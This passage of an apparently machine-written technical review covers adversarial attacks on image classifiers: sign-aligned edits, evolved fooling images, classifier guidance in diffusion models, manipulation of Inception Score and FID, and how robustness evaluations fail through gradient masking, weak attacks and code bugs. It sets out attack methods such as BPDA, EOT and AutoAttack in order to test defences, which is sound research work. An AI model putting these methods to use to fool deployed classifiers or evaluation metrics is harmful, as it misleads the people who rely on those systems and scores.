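
Now choose the sign of each change at random instead. The terms $w_i \eta_i$ are as often negative as positive, so the average shift is zero. The typical shift (its root mean square) is

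$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = 0.0314 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.017$$

This is about 55 times less. When all weights have the same size, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with the size of the image. For Inception v3, which takes 268,203 input values, it would be about 518.

Both edits change every colour value by exactly 8/255, and to a person both look like the same faint grain. A visible edit can produce the same shift in the score. If each of the 192 colour values in an 8-by-8-pixel patch moves by 0.5 in the direction of its weight, the score again rises by 0.96, so someone who sees only the score can't tell the patch from the grain.

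Goodfellow and colleagues tried the sign-aligned edit on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the edit raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and people could not readily see what the added pattern had to do with 3s or 7s. They also trained a neural network on digits with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to see whether that would protect it. The network still mislabelled 86.2% of images edited with the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise. Random changes almost never point in the harmful direction, so the network learned little from them.

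For a CNN, the same calculation holds roughly over a small budget, with the gradient in place of the weights.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. Their main method, an evolutionary algorithm, picks an image from a population, changes it at random and runs it through the network. If the new image gets a higher probability for some class than any earlier image did, it becomes the champion for that class. This search uses no gradients, so a network can be fooled without white-box access, just by optimising the number that will later serve as the score.

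Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each colour value mutates separately, and the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces patterns with symmetry and repetition. On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. The static reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural images. Nguyen and colleagues judged that a person who didn't know the intended class would not recognise it in the picture. The true label of most of these images would therefore be the "garbage class" that Tramèr and colleagues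 allow for.

The indirect encoding can produce recognisable objects. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolve pictures in this encoding by selecting the ones they like, and some of the results are recognisable to both people and AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images too, but when they used the network instead of people to select pictures, the search mostly produced patterns that the network classified as objects but people could not recognise.

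These patterns contain some features of the classes they are assigned to. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. A search that maximises the probability of a class needs to produce only the features that separate it from the other classes, not a whole object. Nguyen and colleagues relate this to the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given the image. A generative model of the full joint distribution also gives $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. An ordinary classifier has no $p(x)$, so it cannot use it to discount a strange input, and its classes can extend over large regions of image space that contain no photographs.

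*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes an attempt to repair the networks by adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. On MNIST, 15 rounds of this made no difference. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class, so it had learned to detect the style of the patterns rather than the absence of an object. When the search optimised the average score of three different networks, it still reached at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. A second classifier is therefore a useful check only if the search doesn't use it.

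### Two conclusions to keep apart

When an optimised edit changes the classifier's answer, the researcher has shown control over $f$, because the method found an edit that produces the desired answer. For a claim about security, that may be all that matters. Whether the visible content changed is a separate claim, and the support that the label change gives it depends on this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{label changes} \mid \text{content changed})}{P(\text{label changes} \mid \text{content unchanged})}$$

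Suppose an artist edits photographs without consulting the classifier $f$, and the label changes for 90% of the edits that alter the content and 2% of those that don't (these numbers are invented). The ratio of these two probabilities is 45, so someone who began with even odds that the content had changed would become 98% sure of it after seeing the label change. Now suppose the edit comes from an attack that nearly always changes the label while leaving the content alone. Both probabilities are then close to one, so their ratio is too, and seeing the label change barely changes the odds.

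The ratio can improve if something other than $f$ restricts the edit. A pixel budget doesn't help, because it makes the edit less likely to change the content. A model of realistic images might help, and many recent methods for generating and editing images combine such a model with a classifier.

### Classifier guidance

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, researchers add Gaussian noise to photographs in many small steps, until nothing of the picture remains, and train a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and work backwards. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced classifier guidance as a simple way to trade the diversity of the generated images for fidelity. Researchers have since used it for counterfactual explanations as well. One step of guided generation, from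 a noisy image $x_t$ to a slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$, runs as follows:

1. The diffusion model predicts the mean $\mu_t$ of the cleaner image. The amount of randomness at this step is $\Sigma_t$.
2. The classifier computes the probability of the wanted class $y$ for the noisy image, and backpropagation gives the gradient of its logarithm with respect to every colour value.
3. The sampler shifts the mean in the direction of that gradient, with $s$ setting the strength:

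$$\mu_t' = \mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

4. The sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ at random from a normal distribution around the shifted mean, and the next step begins.

A targeted attack uses the same gradient as step 2, since its usual loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Unlike an attack, guidance doesn't limit how much the pixels can change, and the diffusion model moves the image back towards realistic ones at every step.

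Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe the overall effect as sampling approximately from a modified distribution. They start from a diffusion model that already receives the class as an input, and guidance of strength $w$ turns its distribution $p(x_t \mid y)$ into

$$\tilde{p}(x_t \mid y) \propto p(x_t \mid y)\; p_{\text{cl}}(y \mid x_t)^{w}$$

where $p_{\text{cl}}$ is the classifier's probability. With $w = 4$, an image that the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 gains a factor of $2^4 = 16$ over an equally realistic image at 0.45. The formula rewards anything that raises the classifier's probability, whether or not people can see it. Ho and Salimans therefore point out that one can interpret guided sampling as a gradient-based attack on the classifier.

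### Scores that themselves rely on a classifier

This would matter less if researchers judged the results by independent means, but the two usual scores also come from a classifier, normally Inception v3. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, give both formulas. The Inception Score (IS) is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

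Here $p(y \mid x)$ is Inception's output for one generated image, $p(y)$ is its average output over the whole set, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is high when Inception labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. It ranges from 1 to the number of classes and does not compare the generated images with real ones.

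The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare generated images with real ones. It uses Inception's features, the internal values that the network computes on the way to a label. Researchers compute these for a real set $R$ and a generated set $G$, summarise each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and calculate

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_R - \mu_G \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

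where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Ho and Salimans asked whether guidance improves Inception-based scores simply because it fools classifiers. The guiding classifier is a separate network from Inception, since it has to work on noisy images, so this worry applies only if features that mislead the guiding classifier also mislead Inception.

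To find out whether the gains require a classifier's gradients, they removed the guiding classifier. They trained one diffusion network that usually received the class label but sometimes had to do without it. At each step of generation they ran it both ways and combined the two noise predictions:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

This exaggerates the class label's effect on the prediction. The following results are for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

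| Guidance strength $w$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

Ho and Salimans's best FID, 2.43, beats the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol obtained with a classifier. (Ho and Salimans write that FID decreases as guidance gets stronger, but their tables show it rising beyond $w = 0.3$.) The experiment shows that a method can score well without following any classifier's gradients, but not how much of the earlier gain from classifier guidance was adversarial.

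The last row is a reason to distrust the Inception Score even without a deliberate attack on it. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) lists a score of 331.9 for real ImageNet photographs, and Alfarra and colleagues measured 250.7. The conditions differ, but 421 is far above both, even though strongly guided images have oversaturated colours and look less natural than photographs.

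Alfarra and colleagues attacked the Inception Score and the FID with edits too small for people to see, changing each colour value in ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale. Edits that made the Inception classifier less confident reduced the Inception Score from 250.7 to 2.9. Edits that pushed each photograph's features away from their original values raised the FID between the edited and original photographs from 0 to 7,929.

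They also optimised random noise until it scored well. The resulting images still looked like noise but reached an Inception Score of 136.8, well above the 82.5 of the unguided diffusion model in the table. A second set of noise images reached an FID of 1.05, better than the table's best value. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the diffusion model, because the attack matched each noise image to the features of a particular real photograph. Even so, neither score guarantees that the images show anything recognisable.

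Replacing Inception with an adversarially trained version, one trained on attacked images, made FID much harder to manipulate. The edits of size 0.01 then raised it to only 4.5, which is small on the new version's scale. For faces generated by StyleGANv2, a well-known image generator, the distance to real faces was 2.65 with the ordinary FID and 113.8 with the new one. But edits of size 0.03 raised the new FID to 264.6, so it can still be manipulated.

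### When guidance fails its own classifier's test

A classifier does not always accept images made with its own gradients, as Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) found in *GradCheck*. They made simple pictures, each showing one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background, and trained a diffusion model on them without class labels. They then trained two classifiers of the same design, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with diffusion noise. They call the second classifier robust, meaning robust to this noise, not adversarially trained. Both were over 99% accurate on clean pictures. On noisy ones, the robust classifier was right 64.1% of the time and the non-robust one 26.65%, which is close to guessing.

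Each classifier guided the generation of 64 images and then labeled them itself. The robust classifier found the wanted class in 62 of its images (96.88%), and the non-robust one in only 10 (15.63%). The Wilson interval for the non-robust classifier runs from about 9% to 26%, so it did no measurably better than the 25% expected if the four balls came up equally often. Its FID was also much worse, at 126.5 against 26.6 for the robust classifier.

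The gradients explain much of the failure. With the non-robust guide, the gradient directions at successive steps were almost unrelated, so their effects added up to little, much like the random signs in the linear case. Guidance also computes most of its gradients at noisy images unlike any in the non-robust classifier's training data, and a change that raises the probability for those images may not raise it for the finished picture. PGD, by contrast, computes its last gradients at nearly the same image that the classifier will score. The failure therefore doesn't show that this classifier would resist an ordinary attack.

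Vaeth and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, the diffusion model estimates the finished image from the noisy one in a single step, and the classifier computes its gradient through that estimate. This raised the non-robust guide's success rate to 39.06%. The second uses Adam, an optimisation method that keeps running averages of past gradients, to steady the direction. Adam alone did not change the success rate, but the two repairs together raised it to 85.94%, with an FID of 24.3. The same combination lowered the robust guide's success rate to 78.13%. With only 64 images per condition, small differences in FID mean little, but the non-robust guide's rise from 10 successes to 55 is far too large to be chance.

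In a follow-up with larger samples, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that without repairs, a non-robust guide disrupted the process so much that it produced no samples. Their best repair combined the one-step estimate with a moving average that gives 99% weight to past gradients and 1% to the new one. On a three-class version of the sports balls, the guide then labelled 91.05% of 50,176 images "baseball", up from 29.63% without guidance. The FID against real baseballs alone fell from 155.2 to 18.5. FID is computed with Inception, which took no part in the guidance, so this drop is better evidence that the pictures changed than the 91.05% is.

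The result for faces was less clear. The guiding classifier labelled over 99% of 1,024 generated faces "female", as intended. But the FID against real faces with that label fell by only 7.5 points, and Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as only slightly altered, towards what the classifier takes to be female features. About 64% of the training faces were labelled "female", so many of the generated faces probably needed no change. The success rate could therefore be 99% even if the faces that did need a change were altered only modestly, and only human viewers could tell how many of those now look like women.

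### Why robust classifiers produce visible features

Gradients from an adversarially trained classifier behave differently. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss within a budget. In the notation of Santurkar and colleagues, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y)\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. The linear case suggests why this affects what the gradients look like. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, so that the margin $y\,s(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. Centre the colour values, leave out the constant $b$, and let $d_i$ be the average of $y x_i$, which is half the difference between the two class averages at position $i$ when the classes are equally common. The average margin is $\sum_i w_i d_i$. The worst edit within the budget subtracts $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$,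 a term that also appears in the adversarial loss Goodfellow and colleagues derived. If each weight has the same sign as $d_i$, what remains is

$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\big(|d_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

A colour value that differs too little between the classes ($|d_i| < \varepsilon$) now reduces the margin, so training tends to shrink its weight. The classifier comes to depend on larger differences, which people are more likely to see. This is only a sketch, since it ignores relations between pixels. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on edits made with the fast gradient sign method, its error rate on such edits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

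Santurkar and colleagues used the effect to generate pictures using only a classifier. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of one class, then ran targeted PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard CNN. Randomly selected results look like members of the class, although some of the typical colours may come from the starting image. The same procedure turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges. An attack on such a classifier can therefore change an image's true label as well as the predicted one.

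A score can still be inflated when the image has visible features. On ImageNet, images generated by Santurkar and colleagues had a higher Inception Score than those from BigGAN, a leading generator of the time (259.0 against 233.1), but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their images being "essentially adversarial examples", which transfer to Inception and make it confident.

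Human judgements offer evidence that doesn't depend on Inception. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used an adversarially trained classifier to guide a diffusion model. The resulting images had a better FID than those guided by an ordinary classifier, and human raters preferred them.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts two accounts. On one, adversarial training leads the network to learn more high-level features. On the other, it keeps the gradients closer to the image manifold, the set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel values. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, obtained visible structure in a way that fits the second account. They computed a classifier's gradient through a diffusion model's one-step estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean image, as in the first repair from *GradCheck*,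 and proved that for an ideal diffusion model

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[m \mid x]$$

Here $x$ is the noisy image, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $m$ stands for the clean images that could have produced $x$ (scaled as the diffusion process requires). By the chain rule, this matrix multiplies the classifier's gradient, stretching it along the directions in which plausible clean images differ and shrinking it along the others. This removes most of the fine grain that no plausible image contains. When Sastry and colleagues gave a guiding classifier both the noisy image and the estimate, its gradients looked more structured, but FID on ImageNet improved only slightly, from 5.44 to 5.24.

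An edit may visibly change an image but change the wrong part of it. When the task is too easy, a robust classifier can learn to rely on backgrounds instead of objects. Santurkar and colleagues found this in some of their classifiers for horses and zebras. Following the gradients of such a classifier does not meaningfully translate one animal into the other.

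## What a failed attack shows

If an attack changes the classifier's answer within the budget, it has produced an image that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone can check that image. If the attack fails, the researcher knows only that this search found no such image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that someone defending a classifier with changes meant to make it harder to fool therefore has to show that every attack fails, because a single successful method is enough to beat the defence.

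### Upper and lower bounds

For most networks, nobody can check every edit within the budget, so researchers count the images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. Doldo, Everett and colleagues explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that this count gives only an upper bound on the real robust accuracy, and that a stronger attack lowers the bound towards the real value.

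A lower bound requires a proof. For the linear classifier described earlier, no edit within the budget can move the score by more than $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which was about 0.96 in the CIFAR-10 example. An image with a score of 1.5 therefore keeps its label whatever the attacker does within the budget, while an image with a score of 0.5 may lose it. For a deep network, researchers usually can't compute the exact limit, but they can compute a cautious one that may overstate how far the scores can move. An image that passes this stricter test is certified. An image that fails it might still be robust, so the certified share can be too low but not too high:

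$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{real robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The two bounds can be close together. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network trained for certification. Its certified accuracy was 93.32%, and its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%. The difference is 64 of the 10,000 test images, which were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The network's creators had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, so most of the original gap came from a weak attack rather than a weak proof.

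Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with larger budgets. A certificate also covers only one norm and one budget, so a sticker or a rotation could still change the classifier's answer. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

### Searches that stop too early

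An attack can fail just because it takes too few steps. On an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255, Doldo and colleagues found that PGD needed a median of three steps to change the label of an ImageNet photograph. Defended networks are harder to judge because some images take thousands of steps, although PGD still works quickly on most of the images whose labels it can change. The usual recommendation is at least 1,000 steps, but Doldo and colleagues estimate that one such evaluation on ImageNet takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the whole training set.

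Extra steps don't help if the search repeats itself. In ordinary PGD with a fixed step size, the next image depends only on the current one, so if the search returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same loop forever. This often happens when the best direction leads outside the budget. The projection pulls the image back to the edge, the next step overshoots to one side, and the step after that returns it to where it was. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as an image recurs, which gives exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% less computation.

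Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts its step size instead of keeping it fixed. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. It also carries over part of the previous step, which makes loops less likely. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. But Doldo and colleagues found that it often does no better than PGD with a fixed step. Someone who wants the tightest upper bound doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because they can run both attacks and count an image as robust only if both fail.

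### Gradients without a useful signal

PGD also fails when the gradient doesn't point towards a harmful edit, even if one exists. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can arise from arithmetic alone. With the usual loss (cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$), the gradient for an image with correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

If the network is so confident that the computer rounds every $p_j$ in this sum to 0, all the terms vanish. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the image doesn't change. A defender can cause this without changing any of the network's answers by multiplying all its scores by a large number. For example, scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the scores are multiplied by 1,000, the probabilities become 1 and 0 after rounding.

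Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.67%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack was enough to give a far more accurate result. To avoid having to look for the right constant, they designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

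$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. With a targeted version of this loss, Auto-PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 41.16%.

Other defences process the image in a way that has no usable derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to one of a few levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way round this called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

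1. Run the image through the full defence and the network as usual.
2. On the way back, replace the troublesome step with a similar function that has a derivative. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing.
3. Use the resulting approximate gradient in an ordinary attack.

The approximation is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more of them, but the errors tend to average out.

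Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who wrote that paper in 2018, used BPDA and related techniques on nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving 0% to 9% accuracy, and the seventh partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the better of them still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

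Masking can occur without unusual components. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a strong case in networks with an ordinary, fully differentiable convolutional front end.

### Models whose answer varies between runs

Some defences add randomness, for example by shifting or resizing the image differently on each run. The gradient from one run may then be a poor guide to the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs:

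$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient from run $k$, and the defence makes new random choices on each run. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients, which makes the random errors about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times smaller if they are independent. Their attacks reduced the robust accuracy of one randomised defence, which was combined with adversarial training, from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

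Randomness doesn't always stop plain PGD. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* tested ensembles that choose among several networks at random. When the networks had the same design and ordinary training, PGD needed no averaging to find edits that fooled all of them. An ensemble of more diverse networks withstood PGD, but a stronger set of attacks lowered its accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members.

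Random answers also make it easy to mistake a chance error for a successful attack. Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain unedited image on 5% of runs. If an attack checks the label after each of 100 steps and stops at the first wrong answer, it will find one 99.4% of the time even if its edits do nothing (assuming independent runs). The researcher therefore has to measure the error rate on the final image over fresh runs and compare it with the rate on the unedited image over the same number of runs. Croce and Hein report averages over five runs.

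### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would work without tuning, because many researchers had overestimated their own defences by attacking them with badly chosen settings. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest edit that changes the label, aimed at nine target classes.
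- The Square Attack with 5,000 queries, which uses no gradients and so isn't affected by masking.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on an image and counts it as robust only if all four fail, since any one of them can fail badly. Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

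Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with published robustness claims, not counting randomised ones. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in every case but one, where the two figures were within 0.03 percentage points of each other. In 13 cases the drop was more than ten points. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did comparatively well, with its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several newer defences that had claimed to beat it were much weaker.

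AutoAttack's fixed recipe has limits. Its DLR loss needs at least three classes, because it uses the third-largest score, and the targeted version needs at least four. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, tested leading attacks on ensemble defences and found that attacks that work well on single networks may give inaccurate results on combinations of them. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

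### Why adaptive attacks are still needed

An adaptive attack is one that a researcher designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. By 2020, nearly all newly published defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its creators had claimed. The creators of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

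The techniques behind these attacks were already well known, but people had misapplied them. Many had tested their own defence with an attack that once broke a different one, without adjusting the attack to fit. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the original ones and mostly consisted of gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

The choice of loss matters because a higher loss doesn't always mean a better attack. Suppose a classifier gives an edited image's correct class a probability of 0.30 and ten other classes 0.07 each, so its answer is still right. Another edit gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. The answer is now wrong, but the cross-entropy loss is lower than for the first edit. An attack that maximised this loss perfectly would choose the first edit and fail. Tramèr and colleagues look for losses where a higher value always means a stronger attack.

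They also sometimes used black-box methods instead of gradients, or chose an image from another class and edited the original until its internal features in the network matched those of the chosen image. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so they conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. They claim only that the original tests gave too little reason to believe in the ideas behind the defences, not that those ideas are worthless.

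### Successes that do not count

A reported success can also be false. An attack can change colour values by fractions, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers. If an attack changes a value from 100 to 100.4, saving the image rounds it back to 100. If every change in the edit is rounded away like this, the saved image is identical to the original and the classifier gives it the original label.

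Attacks that look for the smallest possible edit are the most likely to lose their effect. Croce and Hein left FAB out of their tests on randomised models because it returns images on or very near the decision boundary, where even a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the change in label. Rounding the pixels could also undo it, and can push an edit slightly over the budget. For example, a budget of 0.031 equals 7.905 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which rounds to 8. Researchers can test for both problems by saving the edited image, reloading it, and checking its label and its distance from the original.

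Larger breaches of the budget usually come from mistakes in code. One of them led to a public dispute over whether an attack had broken a defence.

### The dispute over multi-resolution self-ensembles

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that gives the network several noisy versions of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers into one answer. They reasoned that an edit made to fool the full network often fails to fool its intermediate layers. The defence withstood several leading attacks, and edits made against it visibly resembled the target class.

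In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that their adaptive attack reduced the defence's accuracy to near zero.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack and found a bug, which he documented two months later in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025). The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code correctly limited the change within each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes added up. In Fort's replication, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. Twenty rounds could take it to 160/255, enough for noise to overwhelm the picture. Zhang confirmed the error by email, and Tramèr publicly called it "an unfortunate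 mistake".

With the budget enforced, Fort measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and concluded that the defence retains meaningful robustness. He described the figure as preliminary. He also tested a stronger model than the one Zhang and colleagues had attacked, which was based on a public demonstration notebook. More importantly, the figure is the accuracy that remained under Fort's own attack, so it is an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it.

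Fort also argued that some successful edits within the budget had changed what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two edited images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images with a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens.

Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein then joined the original team to correct the attack paper. Croce and Hein created AutoAttack. The corrected version acknowledges the bug and reports that, within the budget of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. It attributes the earlier high figures to gradient masking, explains why AutoAttack alone had fallen short, and includes a separate script for checking the results.

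Fort was right about the bug, and the original near-zero figures were wrong. But the corrected results still support the attack paper's main claim, because the remaining 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under AutoAttack. Fort's figure of over 20% and the corrected 14% on CIFAR-100 are compatible because they are upper bounds for different models.

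### Current practice and what to check

Many researchers now use RobustBench, a public leaderboard and software library that tests models with AutoAttack. It restricts which models it accepts, to keep out defences that only disable gradient-based attacks. The maintainers want to list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reliably measured for each model, and they welcome outside adaptive attacks when AutoAttack's output suggests that a figure may be too high. The example in RobustBench's documentation, a CIFAR-10 network with 59.53% robust accuracy, was the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests but no longer tops the leaderboard. New models and new attacks can both change the ranking, so anyone quoting a leaderboard figure should give its date.

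Attacks still take enough computation to limit what researchers test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses RobustBench but evaluates only 5,000 ImageNet images, five per class. At a robust accuracy of 50%, sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points either way. The paper also retests the original models under the same attack settings instead of copying their published figures, which makes the comparison fairer. Doldo and colleagues found that on ImageNet, plain PGD typically comes within one percentage point of RobustBench's set of attacks, which takes much more computation. Plain PGD is therefore a reasonable first test, as long as the gradients are usable.

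*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that they may not be:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the edit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds harmful edits that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

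One of the defences in Croce and Hein's tests clearly shows the black-box sign. The black-box Square Attack left it with 20.44% accuracy, while the two versions of the white-box Auto-PGD left it with 39.99% and 32.34%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, found something similar with the defence DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images. Its creators had claimed high white-box robustness, but edits made on other networks could fool it. Those edits had a budget of 16/255, so they refute the claim only if it covers changes of that size.

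A failed attack is especially easy to interpret when the edits have no size limit. If every colour value may change by up to 255/255, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for voting ballots, reports that one such attack still left 16% accuracy. It treats this as evidence of gradient masking rather than robustness, and works on a better attack.

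Impossible results can also reveal a bug. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence paper whose own figures showed that its evaluation was flawed. When he changed one line of the code, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

A reader of a robustness claim should therefore ask for the following:

1. A plot of accuracy against the number of steps, to show that more steps no longer lower it.
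2. A plot of accuracy against the budget, extending to a budget large enough to permit any image.
3. Results from AutoAttack and from an attack designed for this defence, including an account of what the researchers tried without success.
4. For a randomised model, the number of gradients averaged per step and the spread of results over repeated runs.
5. The largest pixel change from the original image, measured on saved files by code separate from the attack.
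6. The model's weights and the edited images, so that other people can check the successes and try to break the images that survived.

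## When the edit changes what the image shows

Researchers who measure robust accuracy count every label change within the budget as a mistake by the classifier. This is valid only if the edited image still shows what the original showed. Suppose an edit turns a 3 into what people read as a 5. The correct answer is now "5", but the researcher would record that answer as a successful attack and would count the wrong answer, "3", as robust.

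### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues, who added the "garbage class" to the oracle, name and define each kind of failure. Both definitions start from an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly and require the edited image $x^*$ to stay within the budget, $\lVert x^* - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon$.

A sensitivity adversarial example changes the classifier's label:

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x)$$

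An invariance adversarial example changes the true label while the classifier's label stays the same:

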